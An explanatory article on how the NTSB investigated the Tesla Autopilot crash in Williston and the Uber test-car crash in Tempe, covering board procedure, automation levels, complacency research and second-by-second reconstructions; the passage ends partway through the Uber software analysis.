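# NTSB investigations of Tesla Autopilot and Uber self-driving crashes

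## How the NTSB investigates a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It determines their causes and recommends changes, but it cannot write safety rules or order a recall. The NTSB investigated three fatal road crashes that happened between May 2016 and March 2018 while software was doing some or all of the driving. Two of the crashes killed drivers who were using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance suite, one near Williston, Florida, and the other in Mountain View, California. In the third, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's reports on these crashes are early examples of an independent accident board examining systems that rely partly on machine learning.

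Under the board model, an independent body determines causes and issues recommendations, while courts decide liability and a regulator makes the rules. This division explains much of what the NTSB could and could not do in the three cases.

### Mandate and powers

The board dates from 1967 and took its present form under the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which separated it from the Department of Transportation. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, the separation was meant to let the board examine a transport system whose regulators might be part of the problem. The President appoints its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may come from one party, and at least three must be technically qualified in fields such as accident reconstruction or human factors, according to the copy of the statute in FedLexGraph's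 *Chapter 11*.

The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident, but it chooses which road crashes to investigate. It has about 400 employees, and roughly 37,000 people a year were dying on US roads at the time of the Tesla and Uber crashes. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives its annual caseload as about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents and about 60 accidents in all other modes together, while the NTSB's *The Party System*, updated in March 2025, gives about 2,000 and 500. On either count, the NTSB investigates only a small fraction of fatal road crashes.

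The board may not hear of a crash promptly. It learned about the Williston crash from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which opened a defect investigation seven weeks after the driver's death, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). At that time, federal law had the board select highway accidents "in cooperation with a State". Congress replaced those words in May 2024, so the board now investigates "concurrent with any State investigation", according to Counsel Stack's *General authority*, an annotated copy of the provision.

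Once it has opened a case, the board's powers are considerable. Part 831 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lets investigators enter the site, take possession of wreckage and records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas, including for personal electronic devices. The board has priority over other federal agencies, and it alone decides how and when anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. (If the Attorney General concludes that the crash may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes over the lead.)

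If a company ignores a subpoena, the board has to sue in federal district court, which makes enforcement slower. A judge can then punish continued refusal as contempt. The same regulations provide for fines, of at most $1,742 in 2021, but these are for violating provisions on aircraft, autopsies and the families of air passengers, so they give the board little power over a carmaker.

In 2016 and 2018 the law also did not expressly allow the NTSB to make a manufacturer explain its data. The board can subpoena a file, but investigators still need the manufacturer's help if only the manufacturer has the software to read it. Congress added an express power in 2024, after all three investigations had ended. According to Fox Rothschild's *The NTSB and the FAA Reauthorization Act* (2024), the board may now require manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recorded information, whatever the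 board needs to interpret that information, and the equipment's design specifications.

### From launch to vote

The leadership of the relevant office, here highway safety, decides whether to launch an investigation. An investigator-in-charge runs it from start to finish. For a major accident, the board sends a "Go Team" to the scene, often with one of its five members as spokesperson. The investigator-in-charge holds an organisational meeting, names the outside participants and divides everyone into groups. An NTSB employee leads each group, which covers one subject, such as the vehicles, the road or the drivers.

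The NTSB may admit companies and public agencies to an investigation as "parties" if their products, staff or activities played some part in the accident and they can supply technical people. No one has a right to be a party to a highway investigation. Every party representative, except those from federal agencies, signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, agreeing to work under the board's direction and withhold nothing relevant from it. Lawyers and insurers' representatives cannot take part. A party may not publish what it learns without permission, or comment publicly on possible causes before the board adopts its report. If a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings.

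The board can remove a company that breaks these terms, as it did with Tesla during the Mountain View investigation. A removed company loses its place in the investigation and its early access to the evidence, but it can still be subpoenaed.

The NTSB lets the manufacturer join an investigation as a party because the company's engineers know the machine, and a board of 400 people cannot keep specialists on every product that might crash. The company can also begin repairs sooner if it sees the facts early. But it has a great deal to lose from the findings, and Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a work of investigative journalism on aviation cases, reports doubts about the board's independence for this reason. To limit the company's influence, the board confines parties to fact-finding and leaves the analysis to its own staff. This is a real safeguard when the staff can check the facts themselves,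 by measuring a skid mark or downloading a standard recorder, but a weaker one when they can get the evidence only through the company's own tools.

Each group writes and signs field notes, which its chairman uses to prepare a factual report. The parties in the group check the report for accuracy, but the chairman can finalize it without their agreement. The factual reports then go into a docket, an online file that anyone can read. Sometimes the board also holds an investigative hearing. According to the NTSB, witnesses at these hearings testify under oath, and only board members, staff and designated parties may question them.

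Next the staff analyse the evidence and draft a report. Parties can submit their own proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, which also go into the docket, so readers can compare Tesla's or Uber's arguments with the board's conclusions. The draft of a major report goes to a public meeting in Washington, which parties and bereaved families may watch but not take part in. The board's five members vote on the probable cause, changes to the draft and the recommendations (NTSB, 2024).

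The board aims to finish in 12 to 24 months. Williston took 16, Tempe 20 and Mountain View 23.

The probable cause is the board's formal statement of why the accident happened, usually a sentence or two, followed by contributing factors. It matters whether the board places a factor in the probable cause or among the contributing factors. In its Williston statement, the board named the two drivers' errors as the probable cause and the design of Autopilot as a contributing factor. In its Mountain View statement, adopted two and a half years later, it included Autopilot's steering in the probable cause.

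### After the vote

In its guidance to parties, the NTSB describes safety recommendations as the most important product of an investigation. The board can address any deficiency investigators find, even one that was not part of the probable cause, and it can issue urgent recommendations before the report is finished. Each recommendation has a recipient and a number, such as H-19-47 for a highway recommendation from 2019.

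The Secretary of Transportation must by law reply in writing to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable or reasons. States and companies have no such duty. In its letters to the governor of Arizona and to Uber after the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) wrote, "We would appreciate a response within 90 days". It also warned that it makes all replies public and treats one marked confidential as no reply.

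Staff then assess each reply, and the board gives the recommendation a status. A new recommendation is "Open, Await Response". It becomes "Open, Acceptable Response" if the addressee is making suitable progress and "Open, Unacceptable Response" if not. Its final status may be "Closed, Acceptable Action", "Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action" if the addressee met the goal another way, or "Closed, Unacceptable Action" if the board has given up asking. A count of closed recommendations is therefore a poor measure of how many the addressees carried out.

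These labels are the only pressure the board can apply directly. Since 2024, its annual report to Congress has had to list every recommendation to the Secretary that it closed as unacceptable in the past year, with an explanation. This embarrasses the department somewhat but does not oblige it to act.

### Fault and lawsuits

Under section 831.4 of the regulations, NTSB investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", and the board does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The usual argument for this is that the people who know most about a crash often have the most to fear from a finding of fault, and they will talk more freely to someone who is not building a case against them. Leaving fault aside also lets the board look beyond the last person who made a mistake. Investigators can ask why so many drivers stop paying attention when a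 particular system is switched on, whereas a court may need only to establish that a driver was negligent.

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a civil suit for damages. Without that bar, every party would have reason to dispute each sentence of the report as it would in court.

The protection covers only the board's report with its conclusions. Under the board's rules on testimony, litigants may still use the investigators' factual reports. Those who sign the party agreement acknowledge that the facts may be used in litigation, and they give up any claim of privilege over information they received by taking part. A bereaved family can therefore build a case on the speed data in the docket, but its lawyer cannot read the probable cause to the jury. The probable cause can still sound like blame. The Williston statement opens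 with "the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way", which most readers would take as a judgement on the truck driver.

### NHTSA and the self-certified car

NHTSA, an agency within the Department of Transportation, has the binding powers over cars. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and airbags. Its Office of Defects Investigation investigates suspected faults in cars already on the road, and if NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order the manufacturer to recall and repair the cars. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves, sometimes after NHTSA has made clear that it would otherwise act. NHTSA and the NTSB can investigate the same crash at the same time, as they did after Williston. NHTSA looks for a defect in the legal sense, while the NTSB tries to establish why the crash happened, which can include examining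 NHTSA's own conduct.

No federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the model meets the standards, and NHTSA checks some vehicles afterwards. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design before anyone may carry passengers in it. When the NTSB investigates an air crash, it can therefore examine the FAA's certification work to find out what the regulator knew, which tests it accepted and where it went wrong.

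Autopilot had no certification record. No federal standard covered a system that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, so Tesla had nothing to certify for it and NHTSA had not approved it. After a death, investigators had to get from Tesla the kind of information that an aircraft maker would have had to show a regulator beforehand.

### Levels of automation and recorded data

The NTSB describes these systems in the terms of SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

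| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly, as in automatic emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, under set conditions | Takes over on request |
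| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, under set conditions, and can stop safely unaided | Need not supervise or take over |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives wherever a person could | Need not supervise or take over |

Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with a steering function. Either feature alone is Level 1 automation, and the two together are Level 2. In its Mountain View report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB says a Level 2 driver must still monitor the automation, stay aware of traffic, understand the system's limits and be ready to take full control at any moment. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called "automated driving systems" (ADS). Uber was developing an ADS in Tempe, but it was still being tested, so a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Her job was much like a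 Level 2 driver's.

The "set conditions" in the table are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the engineers designed the system. A manufacturer might design a system for motorways without cross traffic, for example. A driver can still switch the system on elsewhere unless the manufacturer builds in a restriction.

Investigators traditionally learn what a car was doing before a crash from its event data recorder (EDR), which stores a short record when it senses an impact. The NHTSA rule in force at the time did not require manufacturers to install an EDR, but any they did install had to record certain data in a common format. These data included speed, throttle and braking for the five seconds before the crash, sampled twice a second, along with seat-belt use and airbag timing. The rule did not require a record of whether any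 automation was engaged or what its sensors had detected. This had been adequate for ordinary crashes, but after a crash on Autopilot, the standard record could show that the car had not braked without showing whether the driver or the software had been controlling the brakes.

### Automation complacency

A Level 2 system changes the driver's job from driving to watching a machine drive, which people do badly. After an automated system has worked reliably for a long time, a person can start to monitor it less closely. This is called automation complacency, and the NTSB draws on decades of research into it, mostly from aviation.

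In the classic experiment, published in 1993 as *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three jobs at once in a simplified flight simulation. The volunteers kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand. An automatic routine was supposed to spot and correct engine malfunctions, and the volunteers were to step in whenever it missed one. For some groups, the routine caught either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions throughout. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

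Volunteers whose automation kept changing caught 82% of the malfunctions that it missed. Those whose automation was constant caught 33%.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the two manual tasks so that people only had to watch the engine gauges. They then noticed the failures well, no matter how steady the automation was. So the volunteers in the first experiment had been able to see the failures, but had shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. That is sensible only as long as the automation catches every failure.

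Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. If that is right, a warning in the owner's manual is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

How far the laboratory results apply to motorway driving is debatable. The volunteers were in no danger, and a driver who fears for his life may watch more carefully. But even with the better routine, the volunteers missed one malfunction in eight. A driver-assistance system that failed as often as the one in the experiment would frighten its owner into paying attention within minutes, whereas one that works for months gives him reason to look elsewhere and little practice at noticing failures.

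## Williston, Florida, 2016: a Tesla on Autopilot and a crossing truck

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane divided road west of Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path, towards a side road. The car struck the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone. The car continued for about 910 feet, going through two wire fences and hitting a utility pole. The truck driver was unhurt.

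Autopilot was controlling the car's steering and speed at the time. According to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, this was the first fatal crash of a vehicle with driving automation engaged.

### The last two minutes

The driver had finished a job in Cedar Key and set off at 3:55 p.m. About six minutes before the crash, he slowed almost to a stop near the town of Bronson, drove manually for a few seconds and switched Autopilot back on. According to the regulator's reconstruction, NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), he then set the cruise control to 65 mph, the speed limit, and raised it three times over the next three minutes. He made the last increase, to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, and the car recorded no further action by him.

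According to the car's log, its speed drifted from 74.1 to 73.9 mph in the final ten seconds before the collision, the brakes stayed off, and the steering wheel never turned more than a degree from straight. The motors began to work less hard about 9.7 seconds before impact because the car had started down a gentle slope. Nothing in the log shows that the car detected the truck. The fault codes begin at 4:36:12.7, when the two vehicles collided.

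The crest of the slope limited how far each driver could see. The NTSB used highway plans to calculate a sight distance of 1,132 feet from the point of impact. At 74 mph, or about 108.5 feet per second, the Tesla took 10.4 seconds to travel that distance. The board gave this as the most time either driver could have had to see the other and respond.

NHTSA's investigator tested the view on the actual road with a rented saloon car and truck. He found that the Tesla driver would have had the whole truck and the intersection in view for about 7.25 seconds. This figure is lower mainly because he started timing only when both were in view.

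But a driver who sees a truck waiting in the median has no reason to brake until it moves. The truck driver told NHTSA that he had stopped there to let another car pass, although his accounts of the crash varied. If he did stop, a loaded truck accelerating at a typical rate would have needed 6.3 to 7.3 seconds to reach the point of impact, so the Tesla would have been roughly 680 to 790 feet away when the truck set off. An attentive driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard, at 0.7 g, would have stopped from 74 mph in about 480 feet, so there was room to stop even on this less generous estimate.

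The truck driver also had time to avoid the crash. A witness travelling behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn. The board concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash.

### How Autopilot checked for an attentive driver

Autopilot needed a supervising driver, but it had no camera pointed at the driver. It judged whether the driver was paying attention chiefly by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of a person's hands was enough to register. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of the regulator's defect inquiry, states that the software also took account of the turn signal and the stalk that sets the cruise speed.

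If the software detected no hands on the wheel for long enough, it began a series of warnings. The car had firmware 7.1, in which the warnings above 45 mph were as follows:

| Stage | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | The message "Hold Steering Wheel" appeared on the instrument panel | After 1 to 5 minutes without detected hands |
| First chime | A chime sounded | 15 seconds later |
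| Second chime | A louder chime sounded | 10 seconds later |
| Slowing | A last message appeared, and the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing | 5 seconds later |

The first warning came sooner on an open road than when the Tesla was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or below, it came only if the car was taking a sharp enough curve. A driver could end the warning sequence at any stage, as often as he liked, by putting a hand on the wheel. At 74 mph, a car travels more than six miles in five minutes.

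The trip to Williston lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. In that time, the system detected the driver's hands on seven occasions, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. It displayed the first warning seven times and went on to the first chime six times. It never reached the second chime. (NHTSA, working from the same log, counted 26 seconds and ten detections.)

The driver had apparently learned how little the system required. It detected his hands for only 1 to 3 seconds after each chime, according to a factual report from the board's docket quoted in WonderHowTo's *NTSB Data Confirms Tesla Crash Victim Wasn't Watching Harry Potter*. The chime came 15 seconds after the first warning, and NHTSA calculated that he took an average of 16 seconds to respond. Over three trips that day, he spent nearly three and a half hours on Autopilot, and the system detected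 his hands for a total of 2 minutes 49 seconds. He received 36 visual warnings and 21 chimes, and he always responded before the louder chime sounded.

He received no warnings in the six minutes after he last switched Autopilot back on, although the system detected his hands for only 3 seconds of that time. His changes to the cruise speed may explain this, if each one restarted the timer. He made the last change less than two minutes before the crash, and the timer could run for up to five minutes.

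This is close to the situation Parasuraman and his colleagues created in the laboratory, but with a far more reliable machine. Tesla had activated Autosteer, the steering function, in October 2015. The driver had since covered 32,565 miles, 81% of them on Autopilot according to Tesla.

### Roads the manual excluded

The board divided the limits on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the software enforces, and soft constraints, which are instructions the driver can ignore. The hard constraints included a fastened seat belt, without which Autopilot would not start, and visible lane markings, which Autosteer needed. The software also held the cruise speed to 45 mph if it could not determine the speed limit.

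Tesla told drivers which roads Autosteer was meant for, but the car did not enforce the restriction. In the owner's manual, Tesla said to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", and elsewhere specified roads with entry and exit ramps. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions. US-27A had driveways and crossings, unlike a limited-access road, where a car should never meet a truck turning across its lanes.

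The software could roughly distinguish these roads using satellite positioning, commercial map data and the camera's readings of speed signs, and it adjusted the permitted speed accordingly. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" and capped his speed at 5 mph over the limit, but it kept steering. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have let him set the cruise control to 90 mph.

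If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on every "non-preferred" road, it would still have been available where the driver died. To prevent its use there, Tesla would have had to block it wherever traffic could cross.

Tesla's descriptions of where to use Autosteer were also inconsistent. It told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, which describes US-27A at the crash site quite well. Christopher Hart, a board member who wrote a concurring statement, pointed out that the road was "arguably a highway" in the manual's terms too, so a driver could have read the warning carefully and still thought he was obeying it.

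### What the investigators had to work with

The board's team arrived on 13 July, 67 days after the crash. By then the truck's tractor was back in service, so the investigators never examined it. Moving it the day after the crash had made some of the data in its engine controller unavailable. The owner had sold the trailer to a salvage yard, where investigators found it. The truck driver refused to be interviewed, but the board obtained his phone records by subpoena. The board had first classed the case as a smaller field investigation because of the late start, and expanded it once the team found that enough evidence remained.

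Investigators therefore relied heavily on the Tesla's own log. A control unit in the car continually wrote data to a removable memory card, which typically kept everything for the life of the vehicle. The car also sent data to Tesla periodically, but anything recorded since the last upload existed only on the card.

During a joint inspection with the Florida police, a Tesla representative dismantled the car's central display and took out the card. When NHTSA's investigators first saw the car on 22 June, the slot was empty, and a circuit board about four inches square also appeared to be missing. NHTSA later received what it called a "translated copy" of the data.

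Tesla gave the NTSB values for 53 variables and text about 42 error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash. The variables included speed, steering angle, pedal use, the state of the automation and the distance to any vehicle ahead. This was far more data than a standard event data recorder would have held, and it let investigators reconstruct the driver's use of Autopilot almost second by second.

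The data still had large gaps. Tesla could not provide the car's route, so investigators inferred it from the starting point, the speeds and the turns. They recovered some camera images from the card, but these came from an unrelated earlier event, which left investigators with no record of the camera's view as the truck approached.

The car also had no standard event data recorder, which investigators could have read with a tool that anyone can buy. Only Tesla had the software to retrieve and interpret its log, and Tesla was a party to the investigation whose product was under examination. (The other party was the Florida Highway Patrol.)

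NHTSA was able to check the car's logged speeds against the crash site. It calculated from the speeds recorded after the first impact that the car would have travelled about 790 feet in the next nine seconds, which matched the measured distance to the utility pole. This is good evidence that the speeds were right. Investigators had no such test for whether the software had registered an object ahead or whether automatic emergency braking had been on, so both agencies relied on Tesla's interpretation of its own data for those facts.

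The board's tenth finding was that no one can independently analyse or verify the data from highly automated systems after a crash without the manufacturer's involvement. The board did not suggest that Tesla had altered or withheld anything, but it was concerned that it could not have found out if Tesla had. It noted that other manufacturers controlled access to their data in a similar way.

### From a missed truck to a probable cause

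The board found no sign that either driver was tired, that the truck driver was on the phone at the time, or that either vehicle had a mechanical fault that contributed to the crash. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the active ingredient in marijuana, but the board could not tell whether it had impaired him. Side guards on the trailer would probably not have saved the Tesla driver, because engineers typically test such guards at 35 mph, less than half the speed of this impact.

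The board concluded that the car did nothing because its system "was not designed to, and did not" identify the truck. (The board first said "could not", as reported in EHS Today's *NTSB*.) It drew on NHTSA's inquiry for "was not designed to" and relied on the log for "did not". The log showed no collision warning, emergency braking or detected object.

The Tesla's emergency braking activated only if its camera and radar agreed that something was in the way. A chip from a supplier, Mobileye, classified objects in the camera's images using a large set of pictures of the backs of vehicles. The side of a trailer did not count as a true target in that set. The radar was designed to find vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the truck was crossing its path. Engineers had set these limits partly to prevent false alarms, since braking hard for no reason is also dangerous.

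NHTSA surveyed a dozen other manufacturers and found that, up to the 2016 model year, none had designed its emergency braking for vehicles crossing the car's path. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target.

The board therefore could not treat the car's failure to brake as a malfunction. The driver was the only protection against cross traffic, which the road allowed. He had time to react but did not. Because he had gone long periods without a hand on the wheel and had used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, the board concluded that he relied on the system too much and did not understand its limits. It also concluded that Autopilot's design had allowed him to drive like that for so long.

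The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It listed Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because the design "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and his use of the system against Tesla's guidance. The probable cause statement did not cite the car's failure to detect the truck.

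This chain has a weak point, because the board said in its eighth finding that it could not determine why the driver was inattentive, yet it gave a reason in its probable cause statement. News reports had claimed he was watching a film. NHTSA's investigator found a damaged laptop and a mount that had probably been holding it, but no discs or DVD player, and could not establish what the driver had been doing. The board's two statements are compatible if the finding concerns what drew his eyes from the road and the probable cause concerns why he felt able to look away. The evidence for why he felt able to look away is circumstantial but strong, given how he had driven all day.

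The evidence that the driver misunderstood the system is weaker. The board wrote that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it, and the log would look the same if he had known the limits and taken the risk anyway.

Tesla maintained that the driver remained responsible, saying in a June 2016 statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2017) that Autopilot "does not allow the driver to abdicate responsibility". That is a fair description of the instructions, but it fits the data on the system badly, since Autopilot let this driver go almost six minutes without detecting his hands. NHTSA had closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The board did not have to dispute that, because a system can work as designed and still help to cause a crash.

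Hart went further in his statement, which the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. He called the crash an example of what can happen when a company introduces automation "because we can", without enough thought for the people who will use it. He argued that very few owners read the manual, and that those impressed by a car may experiment to see how far they can push it. He also criticised the name "Autopilot" because, although airline pilots know that an autopilot needs supervision, ordinary drivers may assume it doesn't.

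### Firmware 8

On 23 September 2016, about ten weeks after the board's team reached Florida and almost a year before its report, Tesla sent a new version of the software, Firmware 8, to its whole fleet. The update shortened the time before the first warning. On preferred roads at more than 45 mph, a driver with no vehicle ahead now got the warning after 2 minutes, and a driver following another vehicle got it after 3. Between 8 and 45 mph, a driver could still go 10 minutes without a warning.

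The update also introduced a lockout, which Tesla called "three strikes and you're out". After three warnings, Autosteer switched off and stayed off. (The NTSB gives the duration as an hour or until the driver restarts the car in one passage, and as the rest of the trip in another.)

The shorter delay might not have helped at Williston. The driver last changed his speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, so if that restarted the timer, the 2-minute warning would have come too late. The lockout could have helped more, because he received four visual warnings in his first 21 minutes on Autopilot. As the board describes the rule, he would have lost Autosteer well before he reached the truck. But as NHTSA describes it, only drivers who fail to respond adequately to the alerts lose Autosteer, and he always responded eventually. A driver who knew about the lockout could also learn to touch the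 wheel sooner without watching the road.

Autopilot still monitored drivers' attention through the steering wheel, and drivers could still switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough. Two of the board's recommendations addressed these points.

### The seven recommendations

The board adopted its report on 12 September 2017 and issued seven new recommendations. The recommendations for manufacturers went to Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, the six companies it identified as selling Level 2 systems in the United States.

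| Number | Recipient | What the board asked for | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash, including its control status and how often and how long it acted | The 15 items in the existing recorder rule could not show whether the driver or the car was in control |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a method to verify that makers of Level 2 cars limit the systems to the conditions they designed them for | NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles had no explicit performance guidance for Level 2 |
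| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the data defined under H-17-37 as a benchmark for new cars with automated control, and make the data readily available to at least the NTSB and NHTSA | Investigators could not read Tesla's log without Tesla |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Set a standard reporting format, and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the systems on | No one can work out a crash rate without knowing the mileage |
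| H-17-41 | The six manufacturers | Build in safeguards that limit the systems to the conditions they designed them for | Drivers could use Autopilot on roads the manual excluded |
| H-17-42 | The six manufacturers | Develop better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged, and alert him when he is not | A hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking |
| H-17-43 | Two trade associations, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the Association of Global Automakers | Tell members how important the safeguards in H-17-41 are | Companies that did not yet sell Level 2 cars might do so later |

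H-17-41 is in principle the simplest of these recommendations, since Tesla's software already classified roads. It is difficult to apply because it refers to the conditions a system was designed for. The manufacturer defines those conditions, and Tesla had described them in more than one way. A company could comply by enforcing a narrow description or by adopting a broader one that its cars already met.

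In H-17-42, the board left the choice of technology open and did not tell anyone to install a camera. It noted that Cadillac's 2018 Super Cruise system would track the driver's head with an infrared camera on the steering column, and that Toyota had fitted eye-tracking to some Lexus cars. It also listed cars from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that relied on torque, as Tesla's did.

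The board also pointed to a stricter rule about to take effect in Europe that would require a lane-keeping system to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch itself off after a minute. The rule would check only for hands on the wheel, but if the Tesla had followed it, the driver would have had to put his hands there or lose Autosteer about 50 seconds before the crash.

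When a driver ignored every warning, Autopilot stopped the car in its traffic lane. This also worried Hart, but the recommendations do not address it. The board had investigated many crashes in which drivers ran into slowed or stationary vehicles on fast roads, often despite a mile or more of warning signs, and a stopped Tesla would have no such signs. He questioned whether companies should sell such automation if it had no "graceful exit" when something went wrong.

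Finally, the board repeated two recommendations from 2013, H-13-30 and H-13-31, which asked NHTSA to set standards for radio links between vehicles and then require the links on all new vehicles. With such a link, the truck could have broadcast its position and course, and the Tesla would not have needed to recognise the side of a trailer. NHTSA had proposed a rule early in 2017 that left out heavy trucks.

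## Tempe, Arizona, 2018: an Uber test car and a pedestrian

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 struck her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group of the ride-hailing company Uber, which had fitted it with its own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to supervise it and was unhurt.

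Unlike Autopilot, which Tesla was selling to the public, Uber's automated driving system was a prototype, and anyone testing a prototype should expect it to fail. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore focuses on why nothing made up for the software's failure.

Herzberg had set out from a wide landscaped median, where decorative brick paths formed an X that looked like a footway. Signs there told pedestrians not to cross, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that, in the board's view, strongly indicated impairment. The board concluded that it was unsafe of her to cross there, but it could not tell whether she had failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that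 it would slow down. (The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.)

### The final approach

Uber, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation were parties to the investigation. Uber gave investigators data and video from the whole trip and played back the sensor recordings. Investigators used these to reconstruct what the ADS had registered at each moment. Volvo's own control modules had also recorded the car's motion around the time of impact, and those figures agreed with Uber's. But the modules did not record how Uber's software had interpreted the road ahead, so the board relied on Uber's data for that.

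In the table below, "other" labels an object the software could not identify, and "static" means the software predicted the object would not move. The times of the operator's glances come from a camera inside the car.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | – | – | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
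| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static, outside the car's path | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The car is about 243 feet from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Static or along the left lane, changing with the label | The software plans to slow down for a right turn ahead |
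| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path | – |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | There is no longer room to steer around her, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | – | Bicycle | In the car's path | The operator looks up |
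| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The operator turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |
| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | – | – | The operator brakes |

The car lost about 4 mph before the alert sounded, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The board could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

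When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet away. Stopping from 44 mph in that distance takes a deceleration of about 0.19 g, which is gentle braking. The ADS detected her with ample time to stop but did not correctly predict her path.

### How the software lost her path

The software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along the lane.

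Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. With only one recorded position, it usually predicted that an object would stay put. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

Even when a label lasted, it did not help much. When the software classified Herzberg as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle", it assigned her the goal of travelling up the left lane, parallel to the car, and so predicted that their paths would not cross.

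Uber's self-driving system assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's measured speed and direction to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never applied that label.

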